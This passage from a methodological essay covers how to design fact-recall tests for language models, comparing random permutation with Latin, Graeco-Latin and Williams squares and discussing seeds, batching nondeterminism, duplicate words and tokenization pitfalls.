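If a model favoured the subject in 50 versions and the object in 150, the verb's bias would be −50. As in Janik's test, each version contributes a yes or no, and the average over many versions represents the model's response to the sentence with any ordinary names.

The names for each model were its ten most likely completions of sentences such as "She is a woman and her name is". This avoided names that a model barely recognises, but it meant that different models saw different names. Some models also needed a complete sentence, which ended with an invented noun ("was a dax"). For these models, each of the 200 versions used a different invented noun, drawn at random, so that no noun could become associated with a particular couple across the experiment.

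Even after averaging over names, BERT and the medium-sized GPT-2 had a large bias towards the object of the sentence for almost every verb. The names could not explain this, because each had served as both subject and object. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues removed much of the bias by subtracting the average probability that each pronoun received in comparable sentences. This raised the correlation with human judgements from 0.58 to 0.65 for BERT and from 0.22 to 0.38 for GPT-2. They wanted to remove the effect of a word's position in the sentence, whereas a recall test is meant to detect it, but in both cases averaging over names separates that effect from the effect of the names.

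Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, used a test much like Janik's on Mamba, an architecture that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. Each list contained 8 to 128 facts, each linking two people, such as "Mike likes Todd". They generated 50 different lists for each position, partly to average out "lexical artifacts", and found a U-shaped curve of recall by position.

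Generating separate lists for each position is slightly less efficient than querying the same lists at all positions. When positions share lists, an unusually easy list raises accuracy at every position and preserves the differences between them. With separate lists, it raises accuracy only at the position it was made for, which adds noise but no systematic error.

Airlangga and colleagues also varied the verb, using facts such as "Mike loves Sara" and "Olivier hates Alice", and recall in the middle of the list improved. They attribute the change to the way repetition affects Mamba's forgetting, but varying the verb may also have made the right fact easier to find. "Mike loves" gives the model two words that help identify the fact, whereas only the name helps if every fact uses "likes". Randomizing verbs as well as names and objects may therefore change the difficulty of the task as well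 as control for word choice.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) used the most shuffles, in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. They gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated the word at the middle of the list, and measured the probability that each of the other words would come next. If the repeated word is "blue", a model may well predict "sky" wherever "sky" is in the list. They used 5,000 random orders to average out such associations.

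This is 33 times as many lists as Janik's 150, but the pool is 25 times as large, so each word appears in a given position only 10 times on average, compared with 7.5 for Janik. A particular combination, such as "blue" in the middle and "sky" three places later, appears only 0.02 times on average. Strong associations also affect the results more here because Bajaj and colleagues averaged probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. One list in which "sky" receives a probability of 50% raises the average at its position by 0.0001, which is noticeable when many of the averages are tiny.

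They could check whether 5,000 orders were enough because most of the 499 positions showed no position effect. Average probabilities were about the same at all distances from the repeated word, apart from a peak at or just after it in most models and a slight rise towards the end in some. If word associations still had a large influence, this baseline would be jagged. A U-shaped curve over 20 facts has no flat stretch, so in Janik's test it is harder to see by eye whether the words have averaged out, and the counts above are a better guide.

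### What a seed changes

A program usually gets its random numbers from a pseudo-random generator, a fixed calculation that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of numbers with no obvious pattern. Each shuffle uses the next numbers in this stream, so running the same software with the same seed produces the same 30 lists in the same order. Changing the seed produces another 30 lists.

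Five seeds with 30 lists each are statistically no better than one seed with 150, because what matters is the number of independently shuffled lists. Separate seeds are still useful in practice because they give five smaller curves, whose differences show roughly how much a curve from 30 lists varies by chance. Anyone with the code and the seeds can also recreate the exact prompts.

Two seeding mistakes can prevent proper randomization. The first is to restart the generator with the same seed before every list, which makes all 150 lists identical. This is easy to notice because accuracy is then either 0% or 100% at every position. The second is to restart the generator with the same seed between shuffling the names and shuffling the answer words. Both pools have 20 entries, so both get the same new order, and Paul is paired with the guitar in every list. This error is easy to miss because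 the lists look properly shuffled, but counting how many different objects Paul receives reveals it.

Researchers can also use seeds to give different models the same material. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) compares how well models predict a passage after intact text and after the same text in scrambled order. A fixed seed determined the scrambling, so Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B received identical scrambled text, and differences between them could not come from different shuffles. Using the same seeds for every model in a recall test has the same benefit.

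Random permutation can also test whether a result holds when the material changes. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which two Llama models judged which of two segments came earlier in Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. Four seeds were used to make four versions of the novel, each with its four-sentence blocks shuffled and its own 600 questions. Accuracy on these versions did not differ significantly from accuracy on the intact novel, so the models did not need the plot to keep track of order.

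In all these cases, a seed changes the text but not the model. Janik read GPT-J's probabilities directly, so the answer for a given list doesn't depend on the seed. His 150 repetitions are one model's responses to 150 lists, and are not comparable to 150 people with different memories. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues noticed a consequence of this in their results, where human bias scores for the verbs were spread evenly over the scale but the models' scores tended towards the two ends. People can produce a score near the middle by disagreeing with one another about a verb, but a single model, prompted 200 times with different names, mostly gave consistent answers.

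### Sampling, training and hardware

The word "seed" also appears in reports of experiments in which the material never changes. A sampling seed controls a chatbot's random choice of tokens as it writes an answer. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that such an answer is random only in a limited sense. The model will produce the same answer again if the weights, prompt, sampling method, numerical calculation and state of the random number generator are all the same.

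Suppose a model gives "Dublin" a probability of 60% and "Madrid" 30% after "Paul lives in", and Paul does live in Dublin. Janik's rule always marks this as correct, while a test that samples one word at those probabilities marks it correct in about 60% of runs. Repeating the run with 100 sampling seeds gives an estimate of the 60%, but anybody with access to the probabilities could read the exact figure from the first run. Repeated sampling makes sense when a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities. But 150 sampled answers to one list all have the same name at the same position, so they don't reduce the confound. It is better to take one answer from each of 150 shuffled lists.

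A training seed, by contrast, typically sets a network's random starting weights and the order of its training text, so a new training seed produces a new model. Janik's five seeds don't measure how much a second GPT-J, trained from another starting point, would differ from the first. The two releases of Pythia differed in how regularly they showed recency, which suggests that retraining can change results, though their training regimen had also changed.

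Answers can also vary when no seed is involved. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Services process several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Hydari and Iqbal cite an argument from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, that this is often the reason the same prompt gets different answers. The calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but the user can't see or control which other prompts are in it.

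In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B answered one fixed prompt alone and in four different batches, always choosing the top-ranked token. Three of the batches gave the same output as the run alone, but in a batch of eight copies of the prompt, the output differed from the 58th token onwards. This example shows that batching can change the output, but not how often it does. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), accuracy varied across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size, and a higher-precision 32-bit number format brought the variation in the top token's probability close to zero.

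A fact-recall test is fairly safe from rounding differences. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these differences are in the last digits and change the top-ranked token only when the two best candidates are almost tied. A long answer has hundreds of chances for a near tie, any of which can change the rest of the text, but each of Janik's queries depends on a single word. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that the probabilities shift even when the words don't change, so a test that reports exact probabilities will record small differences that don't show up in Janik's ranking. This variation comes only from how the computation is run, so it can't replace testing with new lists.

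When the calculation is fully repeatable, rerunning an identical prompt gives the same answers, so any sampling-error formula that treats the reruns as separate observations will be badly wrong. Cao and colleagues used deterministic decoding for the two open models in their memory experiments, so they ran each condition once and showed no error bars.

They could have learned more by changing the lists, as they did in their experiment on invented objects and locations. That experiment had five replications, each with newly generated words, new pairs and new test questions, so the result didn't depend on one set of words. The open models' scores come from one run per condition, and some of their trends are uneven, notably Mistral's as the lists get longer. Without a second set of lists, we can't tell whether the model or the choice of words caused this unevenness.

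## Exact counterbalancing as an alternative to random permutation

Random permutation balances words and positions only on average, so Ivan might come first in four lists and second in eleven. Counterbalancing avoids this by using a planned set of lists in which every word occupies every position equally often. The method is common in experiments on people, where participants are few. For example, *Synergistic effects of action observation and object affordance on cortical excitability*, the protocol for a stroke study with four conditions, assigns equal numbers of participants to the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC so that practice and fatigue don't favour one condition.

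### Rotation and the Latin square

The same four orders work for four names. Each new list moves the first name to the end:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | Paul | Ann | Mary | Ivan |
| List 2 | Ann | Mary | Ivan | Paul |
| List 3 | Mary | Ivan | Paul | Ann |
| List 4 | Ivan | Paul | Ann | Mary |

This is a Latin square because every name appears once in each row and column. If a model never recalls the fact about Ivan, it misses exactly one answer in four at each position as a result. Four random shuffles have only a 1 in 576 chance of producing a Latin square, and there is about a 32% chance that a given name never appears in a given position.

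Rotating 20 names takes 20 lists, whereas using every possible order would take about 2.4 × 10^18. *BayesBench* (2026) also uses rotation to save effort, asking a multiple-choice question with five options five times instead of 120. It rotates the options to remove the effect of position, which works exactly if each position adds a fixed amount to an option's probability. A recall test instead uses rotation to remove the effect of the words, and for the names it doesn't need that assumption. Even if Ivan's name lowers recall more in the middle of a list, each position's average still includes all the names.

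For lists shorter than the pool of names, the designer can keep just the first few columns of the square, and every name still appears once in each remaining position.

### Balancing the answer words

If whole facts rotate, Ivan has the boat in every list. A designer can vary the pairings by rotating the objects separately from the names. Across four pairings, Paul has the guitar, the bike, the cat and then the boat, and the other people's objects shift in the same way. Running all four orders with each pairing gives 16 lists with 64 facts in total, one for each of the 4 × 4 × 4 combinations of position, name and object. The name, answer and pair effects therefore average to the same value at every position.

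For 20 words, this full crossing takes 20 × 20 = 400 lists and 8,000 queries, compared with 150 lists and 3,000 queries in Janik's random procedure. All 400 possible pairs then appear at every position, whereas the random lists cover only about 125 of them at any given position.

A Graeco-Latin square is much cheaper. It consists of two Latin squares, one of names and one of objects, laid over each other so that each name meets each object exactly once:

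| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List 1 | Paul, guitar | Ann, bike | Mary, cat | Ivan, boat |
| List 2 | Ann, cat | Paul, boat | Ivan, guitar | Mary, bike |
| List 3 | Mary, boat | Ivan, cat | Paul, bike | Ann, guitar |
| List 4 | Ivan, bike | Mary, guitar | Ann, boat | Paul, cat |

With 20 words, this takes 20 lists and 400 queries. The weakness is that each pair appears at only one position. If "Mary is a nurse" is easy to guess, it raises accuracy only at that position, and with 20 answers per position, one lucky guess adds five percentage points. Twenty answers per position also make the accuracy curve imprecise, with a standard error of about 9.5 points when accuracy is 76%. A designer would therefore need several squares anyway, each with the words newly assigned.

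With an odd number of words, one can build a Graeco-Latin square by shifting the names by one place per list and the answers by two. This fails with 20 words, because answers that move two places at a time return to their starting positions after ten lists and never reach half the positions. When the number of words is even, no second square can be paired with a plain rotation. Graeco-Latin squares still exist for every size except two and six, but they need a different construction. For 20 words, one can combine a square of size four with one of size five.

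### Neighbouring words

Plain rotation keeps most neighbouring words together. Ann comes directly after Paul in three of the four rotated lists above. With 20 names, Ann would come directly after Paul in 19 of the 20 lists, compared with an average of one in 20 under random permutation.

Rotating the objects in a fixed order could distort a recall curve. Janik's object pool begins with bike, cat, dog, guitar and piano, so rotating it in that order would nearly always keep the cat beside the dog and the guitar beside the piano. Suppose a model tends to confuse similar objects in adjacent facts. When the rotation puts the dog first, the cat moves to last place, and the model no longer confuses them. Recall would then be slightly better at the ends of the list than in the middle, which would look like primacy and recency.

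A Williams square fixes the neighbours at no extra cost when the number of words is even. The first list takes the words of the pool in the order 1, 2, 20, 3, 19, 4 and so on, and each later list replaces every word with the next one in the pool. For four names, the lists are:

1. Paul, Ann, Ivan, Mary
2. Ann, Mary, Paul, Ivan
3. Mary, Ivan, Ann, Paul
4. Ivan, Paul, Mary, Ann

In a Williams square, each name appears in every position exactly once and directly after each of the other names exactly once. An odd number of names requires twice as many lists. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams square to order ten therapeutic frameworks offered to language models. Each of the ten orders ran three times on each of 15 case descriptions, for a total of 450 runs per model.

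*Rotation Is Not Enough* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) describes a less obvious pattern that rotation misses. Paul's fact might be easier to recall when it comes before Ann's, Ann's when it comes before Mary's, and Mary's when it comes before Paul's. The order Paul, Ann, Mary and its rotations each satisfy two of these conditions, while the reverse order, Mary, Ann, Paul, satisfies only one. Testing only the first order and its rotations would therefore make the facts look easier to recall than they are on average over all six orders, and repeating those tests would never reveal the bias.

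They tested the designs on six-option multiple-choice questions, using seven open models. For each design, they averaged a model's answers over six orders. They then measured how much of the variation due to order remained, using the average over all possible orders as the target. The table shows the results for three of the models.

| Model | Six random orders | Rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|---|---|
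| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.6% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.5% | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8% | 4.5% | 2.0% |

Williams squares beat rotation on all seven models. Circular patterns like the one above may be the reason, but Yuan and Yuan's formal test did not support that explanation. The practical benefit is also uncertain, because accuracy was only 0.69 percentage points higher, below the threshold they had set in advance.

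The figures for random orders are all close to one sixth because averaging over m independent random orders leaves about 1/m of the variation, whatever the model's weaknesses. With 150 random lists, less than 1% would remain. Exact designs therefore have their clearest advantage when a test can use only a few orders.

### A fully crossed recall test

In an October 2026 study, Zhou edited a model's internal state to redirect its answers. The study is a good example of full crossing in a recall test. Its basic unit is a word set of four names and four foods, which form facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat". Every set has new names and new foods, and the four answers in a set begin with different tokens. Many of the foods are dishes with names of several words, such as ackee and saltfish.

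Zhou rotated the facts of each word set through four orders and, within each order, rotated the foods through four assignments to people. Every person and every food occupied every position equally often. In each of the 16 resulting lists, Zhou tested all 12 ways of redirecting the model from one fact to another. This gives 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 cases per word set, or 12,288 cases per model across 64 test sets. Zhou derived the edits from eight other word sets that shared no complete name or food with the test sets.

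The edits made the model answer with the target fact's food in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, while random edits of the same size did so in at most 0.01%. To get an upper limit, Zhou replaced the state with the one the model produced when asked about the target fact, which worked in 92 to 97% of cases.

The 95% intervals were about ±2 percentage points or less. To calculate them, Zhou drew 64 word sets at random from the test sets, with repeats allowed, worked out the success rate, and did this 5,000 times. Each draw kept all 192 cases of a word set together, because cases that share words are not independent.

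Zhou concluded that the models look up a fact by its order of mention and not by the name in the question. A fixed list could not have supported this conclusion, because if Petra always comes first, "the first fact" and "the fact about Petra" are the same fact. Rotating the names allows the effects of position and name to be measured separately. Within a word set, at the layer Zhou edited, the position of the fact in question explained 64% of the variation in Qwen's state between questions, 22% in Gemma's and 44% in Llama's, while the person's name explained at most 2% in any of the models.

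Plain rotation keeps the facts in the same circular order, so the result might have held only for such lists. Zhou therefore also tested orders that rotation can't produce, using lists about two people who each eat one thing and carry another. For edits meant to switch the person, Qwen gave the intended answer 69.7% of the time when Zhou chose the edit based on the facts' new positions, and 9.0% of the time when Zhou chose it based on their old positions.

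In another experiment, Zhou split the 24 possible orders of four facts into two halves, using 12 to make a prediction about the model's internal states and the other 12 as the main test of that prediction. In each half, every fact appears three times at each position and three times directly after each of the other facts. This design requires three times as many orders as rotation, but it also balances which fact directly follows which.

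Exact balance within each word set did not make the result independent of the words. For a later experiment, Zhou drew names and foods from a separate pool, and success on four-fact lists fell from 84.1% to 75.6% in Qwen, from 53.9% to 48.4% in Gemma and from 36.2% to 20.1% in Llama. The calibration also changed, using 16 word sets instead of eight, but that should have helped if anything. The drop in Qwen is about four times the margin of ±2 points, which accounts only for the choice of word sets within one pool.

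### Cancelling word preference by subtraction

With only two words and two positions, exact counterbalancing takes a few prompts and simple arithmetic. Fitch used this approach in September 2026 to study how Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model, chooses between two contradictory documents. In a typical prompt, one document recommends Agile and the other Waterfall (two ways of managing projects), and one is labelled an older guideline and the other a recent update. The model must say which to use.

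Fitch measured the model's preference for Waterfall as

e = ln P(Waterfall) − ln P(Agile)

The unit of e is the nat, a difference of one between the natural logarithms of two probabilities. At zero, the two words are equally probable. At one nat, one word is about 2.72 times as probable as the other, and at two nats, about 7.39 times.

Each word pair appeared in four versions:

| Version | First document | Second document |
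|---|---|---|
| e₁ | older, Agile | recent, Waterfall |
| e₂ | recent, Waterfall | older, Agile |
| e₃ | older, Waterfall | recent, Agile |
| e₄ | recent, Agile | older, Waterfall |

Three averages then separate the three influences:

word preference = (e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)/4

effect of the label = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/4

effect of position = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)/4

Suppose the model prefers Waterfall by 0.8 nats in any context, the "recent" label adds 1.0 to a word's score, and coming second subtracts 0.3. The label effect changes sign when Waterfall is the older recommendation, and the position effect changes sign when it comes first. The four versions then give 1.5, 2.1, 0.1 and −0.5. The third formula yields (1.5 − 2.1 − 0.1 + (−0.5))/4 = −0.3, which is the correct position effect. The 0.8 preference cancels because it is in all four scores, and the formula adds two of them and subtracts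 the other two.

Swapping only the order of the documents would leave e₁ and e₂. Half their difference gives the correct position effect, but their average, 1.8, mixes the label effect with the model's preference for the word Waterfall. Keeping Waterfall in second place and swapping only the labels would leave e₁ and e₄. Their average, 0.5, mixes the position effect with the word preference and has the wrong sign.

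A fourth combination, (e₁ − e₂ + e₃ − e₄)/4, should be close to zero if the three influences are additive. It is exactly zero in the example and was 0.011 nats in the condition Fitch considered cleanest. This check failed in only one of the ten conditions.

The 1.58-nat swing from word preference came from pilot data without this counterbalancing. Fitch calls it six times the position effect in the cleanest condition, 0.265 nats. But in the formulas, 0.265 nats is the distance from the neutral midpoint to either extreme, so the full difference between first and second place is 0.53 nats, and the swing from word preference is about three times as large. That is still enough to hide the position effect completely. Fitch also says that the pilot data fell short of publication standards, so the 1.58-nat figure is best read as a rough warning of how large the artefact can be.

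With counterbalancing, Gemma favoured the first document in all ten conditions, but the effect varied about fivefold, from 0.172 to 0.884 nats. Moving a document from second place to first multiplied the odds of its answer by 1.4 in the condition with the smallest effect and by 5.9 in the one with the largest. The documents disagreed about the same thing in every condition, and only the headings and the wording of the documents changed. Testing with a single prompt template would therefore have given a precise but misleading estimate of how strongly Gemma favours the first document.

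The counterbalancing itself may explain part of this range. Fitch also swapped the sentences between the two documents and averaged the results, but only when the sentences differed, since swapping identical ones changes nothing. The strongest position effect came from identical sentences and the weakest from different ones, so the extra averaging may have weakened the effect when the sentences differed.

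The study used one model, 13 pairs of English nouns from project management, and short prompts with two documents. Choosing between contradictory documents is also a different task from recalling one of 20 compatible facts, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about recall lists. The formulas apply to any test in which two words swap places.

### Choosing between random and exact balance

The table compares the designs for a pool of 20 names and 20 answer words, with every fact queried.

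| Design | Lists | Each name at each position | Each pair at each position | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random shuffles | 150 | 7.5 times on average | 0.375 times on average | vary freely |
| Rotation of whole facts | 20 | once | once for the 20 fixed pairs, never for the rest | mostly fixed |
| Full crossing by rotation | 400 | 20 times | once | names mostly fixed |
| Graeco-Latin square | 20 | once | once in the whole set, at one position | depend on the square |
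| Williams square of whole facts | 20 | once | once for the 20 fixed pairs, never for the rest | balanced |

Exact balance improves precision less than the table might suggest. In the example with the name the model never recalls, it lowers the standard error only from about 3.5 to 3.2 percentage points, and adding about 30 random lists would lower it by the same amount.

A direct comparison supports the same conclusion. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, had six models grade texts by choosing from a list of described scores. The models tended to favour certain positions in the list, so the researchers averaged each grade over ten orders. They compared an exactly balanced set, made up of five rotations and their reversals, with ten random orders and with one fixed order repeated ten times. In ten of 12 comparisons, exact and random balance did not differ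 detectably in how well the grades matched human ratings. In the other two, exact balance was slightly better, by about 0.015 in the correlation. It beat the fixed order in eight of the 12.

Xu and colleagues found that, among the models that improved, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement. A recall curve may be more sensitive to imbalance than their measure because it shows every position separately. But 150 lists are far more than ten, so random permutation should leave less imbalance.

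Random lists are easier to work with than Latin squares. They are independent of one another, so the usual error formulas apply, and a researcher can stop after 90 lists or add 50 more without affecting the design. A Latin square of 20 lists is unbalanced if the researcher stops after 13. Its lists also depend on each other, since the first 19 determine the last. For a square, the usual formula tends to overstate the error because it includes differences between words that the square has evened out. Resampling complete squares avoids this overstatement.

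Exact designs make it easier to compare individual words, because every word is tested at the same positions. These comparisons are useful because a balanced average can look reasonable even when the answers are not. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), models chose between two sides of a dilemma, with the labels A and B swapped half the time. On one dilemma, Anthropic's Opus answered B in all 20 runs with the original labels and all 20 with the labels swapped. Its average was exactly 0.50, the same as for a model with no preference between the two sides. In a recall test, a model that answered "dog" to every question would score exactly 5% at every position of a balanced 20-word design. Scoring each word separately would expose this, with 100% for "dog" and zero for every other word.

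Random permutation protects better than exact counterbalancing against patterns that nobody has thought of. A Latin square balances positions, and a Williams square also balances immediate neighbours, but neither necessarily balances how often the cat comes two facts after the dog. Random shuffling evens out all such patterns on average.

Random permutation is therefore good enough, and simpler, for a test like Janik's, which uses long lists and a model that takes little compute to run. Exact counterbalancing is better when each run takes a lot of compute, when there are only two to six words to arrange, or when the researcher wants to subtract conditions as Fitch did.

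A designer can also combine exact counterbalancing with random permutation by shuffling both word pools before filling in each square. Eight Graeco-Latin squares filled this way take 160 lists, close to Janik's 150, and put every name and every answer word at every position exactly eight times. The neighbours and the placement of each pair change at random from one square to the next.

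## Distinct entries and the choice of words

Shuffling and rotation work only if every query has one right answer and only one fact in the list supplies it. Repeated words break this condition, so no name or answer word in a fact-recall test should occur twice in a list. Janik applied this rule to every list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did the same and also took names and objects from separate sets, so that no word could be a name in one fact and an answer in another.

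Shuffling a pool that has no repeats satisfies the constraint, because it uses each word at most once. If a program instead draws every word from the whole pool, words can repeat. With 20 names, about 27% of four-fact lists would repeat a name, and a list of 20 facts would contain only about 13 different names on average.

### What a duplicate does to the scores

The table shows a sound list of four facts and two faulty ones.

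| Position | All words distinct | Name repeated | Answer repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paul has a guitar | Paul has a guitar | Paul has a guitar |
| 2 | Ann has a bike | Ann has a bike | Ann has a guitar |
| 3 | Mary has a cat | Paul has a cat | Mary has a cat |
| 4 | Ivan has a boat | Ivan has a boat | Ivan has a boat |

When Paul appears at positions 1 and 3, "Paul has a" has two right answers. The prompt is the same for both positions, so the model's top-ranked noun is too. If only "guitar" counts as correct at position 1 and only "cat" at position 3, at least one query is marked wrong, even if the model has kept track of every fact. If either word counts, the score doesn't show which fact the model recalled, and a random choice among the four objects is right half the time instead of a quarter.

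Random order doesn't cure this. Suppose a model remembers every fact but always answers with the latest one about the person. A program draws 20 names from the pool of 20 with repeats allowed. The name at the last position can't come up again, so accuracy there is 100%. The name at the first position comes up again in 62% of lists, so accuracy there is only 38%. In general, accuracy at position i is

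0.95^(20 − i)

which rises smoothly towards the end of the list and looks like strong recency. A model that answered with the earliest fact would produce the mirror image, and more repetitions would only make the false curve more precise.

When Paul and Ann both have a guitar, a correct answer to a query about Paul may come from Ann's fact. Suppose a model ignores the name in the query and gives the object from a randomly chosen fact. If the list has four different objects, the model scores 25% at every position. If the first two objects are both guitars, it scores 50% at positions 1 and 2 and 25% at the others, which looks like a primacy effect even though the model doesn't use the names. Putting the duplicates at random positions averages out the false primacy effect, but overall accuracy is still too high.

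Repeating a whole fact word for word leaves the right answer unambiguous but makes the fact easier to recall. When Janik repeated the entire list before the query, accuracy was well above that with filler of the same length in place of the second copy. It was higher still when filler separated the two copies. Repeating one fact may do little harm to memory of the others. Cao and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 one fact up to four extra times and found no substantial drop in its recognition of the rest.

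### Studying repetition on purpose

Psychologists have long repeated words deliberately in memory experiments. In experiments published in 1974, John Anderson had people learn sentences that placed a person in a location. They took longer to judge whether they had learned a sentence if its person or location appeared in more of the other sentences. The number of facts that share a word is called the word's fan, and the slowdown is called the fan effect. Because people in these tests judge only whether they learned a given pair, each question still has one right answer when words repeat.

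In *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect*, Roberts, Moore and colleagues (2024) recreated Anderson's design for two open models, Mistral and SOLAR. Each prompt had 26 facts such as "The Nurse is in the Studio", with up to three facts per person and per place. They assigned the words at random so that natural pairs, such as a priest in a church, would not keep recurring. They then measured the probability of "present" or "absent" as the next word.

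When the pair was not on the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability the more facts mentioned the person. The number of facts mentioning the place had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. When the pair was on the list, these numbers had no significant effect. Roberts and colleagues suggest that a model can find a pair that is on the list, but when it finds no match, it can't rule out having overlooked one. The evidence is fairly thin because they excluded low probabilities using cut-offs based on the results. They also caution that the effect may be too weak to cause wrong answers.

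Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 lists of 32 facts about people in places and asked about all 32 true pairs and 32 false recombinations. Accuracy was 0.991 when the list had 32 people and 32 places, each used once, and 0.915 when it had 16 people and 16 places, each used twice. Errors rose from about one in 110 questions to one in 12, even though the lists were the same length.

The size of this drop may not carry over to other material. In their larger experiment with invented objects and locations, results were similar with one and two associations per word, and false acceptances began to rise only at three. By twenty, the average log-odds of "old" against "new" for false pairs had risen from −4.7 to about zero, so the model was roughly undecided about a typical false pair.

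A recall test can include repeated names if the query specifies which fact it wants. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of values for 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "landform", and asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell towards zero, roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values per category, and the wrong answers were mostly earlier values of the same category. Accuracy also fell when the prompt length stayed constant, so longer prompts were not the only cause.

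Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, used similar streams but asked for either the first or the latest value. With three values per category, the 39 models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they averaged about 25% on the first value and 3% on the latest. Every model did better on first values over the whole range. On a summary score, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.5 times as high on first values as on latest ones, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored only 1.05 times as high.

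These margins matter when a test repeats a name by accident. The prompt "Paul has a" doesn't specify whether the first or the latest fact about Paul is wanted, so the answer depends on which one the model tends to give. Two models with equally good recall could then produce different curves because one tends to give the first fact and the other the latest.

Repeating a name can lower recall even when the query has only one sensible answer. In one of Janik's experiments, GPT-J's prompt contained ten "has a" facts, ten repetitions of the filler "Humpty Dumpty", ten further facts and ten more repetitions, in that order. The further facts gave the colours of countries on a map, the occupations of ten other people, or the occupations of the same ten people. None contradicted the original facts, but all three kinds lowered recall compared with plain filler, and occupations of the same people lowered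 it the most.

Janik points out that a transformer finds information largely by matching similar tokens, so if a list contains two facts about Paul, a query with his name could match both. Zhou saw this kind of error in Qwen, which sometimes answered a question about what a person eats by naming the thing that person carries. Any filler should therefore also leave out the names in the list, unless the designer wants to study interference.

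Extra text about a person sometimes improves recall. When Janik expanded three facts in a list of 19, for example by adding that Paul's guitar is electric and that he plays it in a garage band, the model recalled those three facts better. The added details were about the guitar, whereas "Paul is a physicist" gave the model a second, competing fact about Paul.

### Tokens and articles

How answer words are tokenized also matters. Janik chose words that GPT-J's tokenizer keeps whole, so that the probability of one token is the probability of the word. Fitch likewise dropped the pair Queue and Roster because one was a single token and the other was two.

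To see the problem, suppose that "trumpet" consists of the tokens "trump" and "et". After "Paul has a", the model gives "trump" a probability of 10%, and after "trump" it gives "et" a probability of 60%. The probability of the whole word is

0.10 × 0.60 = 6%

If "guitar" is a single token with a probability of 8%, and "trumpet" is split into several tokens, the first token of "trumpet" can have a probability above 8% even when the whole word's probability is lower. A scorer that looks only at first tokens would then rank "trumpet" above "guitar", although "guitar" is the more likely word. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a word solves this but takes more computation.

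Some designs need longer answers, such as the dish names of several words that Zhou used. The four dishes in a set began with different tokens, so the first token showed which one the model was naming. Zhou also scored the complete answer and counted it as a failure unless it exactly matched one of the four dishes.

The article at the end of a query can reveal the answer. If "accordion" is the only object that begins with a vowel sound, a model can complete "Ivan has an" correctly even if it has forgotten the fact about Ivan. Ending every query with "a" would instead make "accordion" ungrammatical and so harder to recall. Janik avoided both problems by choosing only objects and occupations that begin with a consonant. Athens could stay in the pool because place names need no article.

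These rules depend on the tokenizer as well as on English. The tokenizers of GPT-J and Pythia were built by starting from small pieces of text and repeatedly merging the pairs that occur together most often in a sample, until the vocabulary is full. GPT-J uses the GPT-2 tokenizer, while Pythia uses one that *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) introduced for an earlier open model. The newer tokenizer has the same vocabulary size, 50,257, but it was built from a different sample and sets some tokens aside for runs of up to 24 spaces, which are common in program code. A word that was barely frequent enough for one vocabulary can therefore be missing from the other.

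This happened to two of Janik's twenty objects, "trumpet" and "Porsche". He could have replaced them instead of scoring only their first tokens. He dropped the noun filter because Pythia's tokens matched words less closely. A strict filter would also have made "Porsche" impossible to get right, since its first token, "P", is not a noun.

The two changes push the scores in opposite directions. Checking only the first token can raise the score for two words and can't lower it for any. Those two words fill a tenth of the places in a 20-fact list, and shuffling spreads them evenly, so the effect on the shape of the curve should be small.

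Dropping the noun restriction can only lower the score, because "new" or "very" can now be more probable than the right object. This affects all twenty words, but probably matters most where recall is weak. At the start of a list, the right object may be more probable than any adjective, while in the middle it may be more probable than the other nouns but less probable than "new". Part of the dip in the Pythia curves could therefore come from the scoring.

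A designer who plans to test several models should first check every word with each model's tokenizer. Checking the word inside the sentence is best, because GPT-2's tokenizer treats a word at the start of a text differently from the same word after a space.

### Related words in Janik's pools

Distinct words can still be closely related. Janik's objects include five musical instruments (guitar, piano, trumpet, keyboard and violin), four makes of car (Toyota, Porsche, Ford and Mercedes), three animals (cat, dog and horse), and a sister and a brother. The other six are a bike, a motorcycle, a camera, a laptop, a house and a boat.

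A model can therefore score far above chance by remembering only each object's category. Suppose it guesses at random within the category. On average, it gets one instrument, one car, one animal and one sibling right, plus all six of the remaining objects if each counts as its own category. That is 10 out of 20, or 50%, compared with 5% for guessing among all the objects. If the model remembers exact objects at the ends of the list and only categories in the middle, its accuracy in the middle will be much higher with this pool than with twenty unrelated animals or twenty foods.

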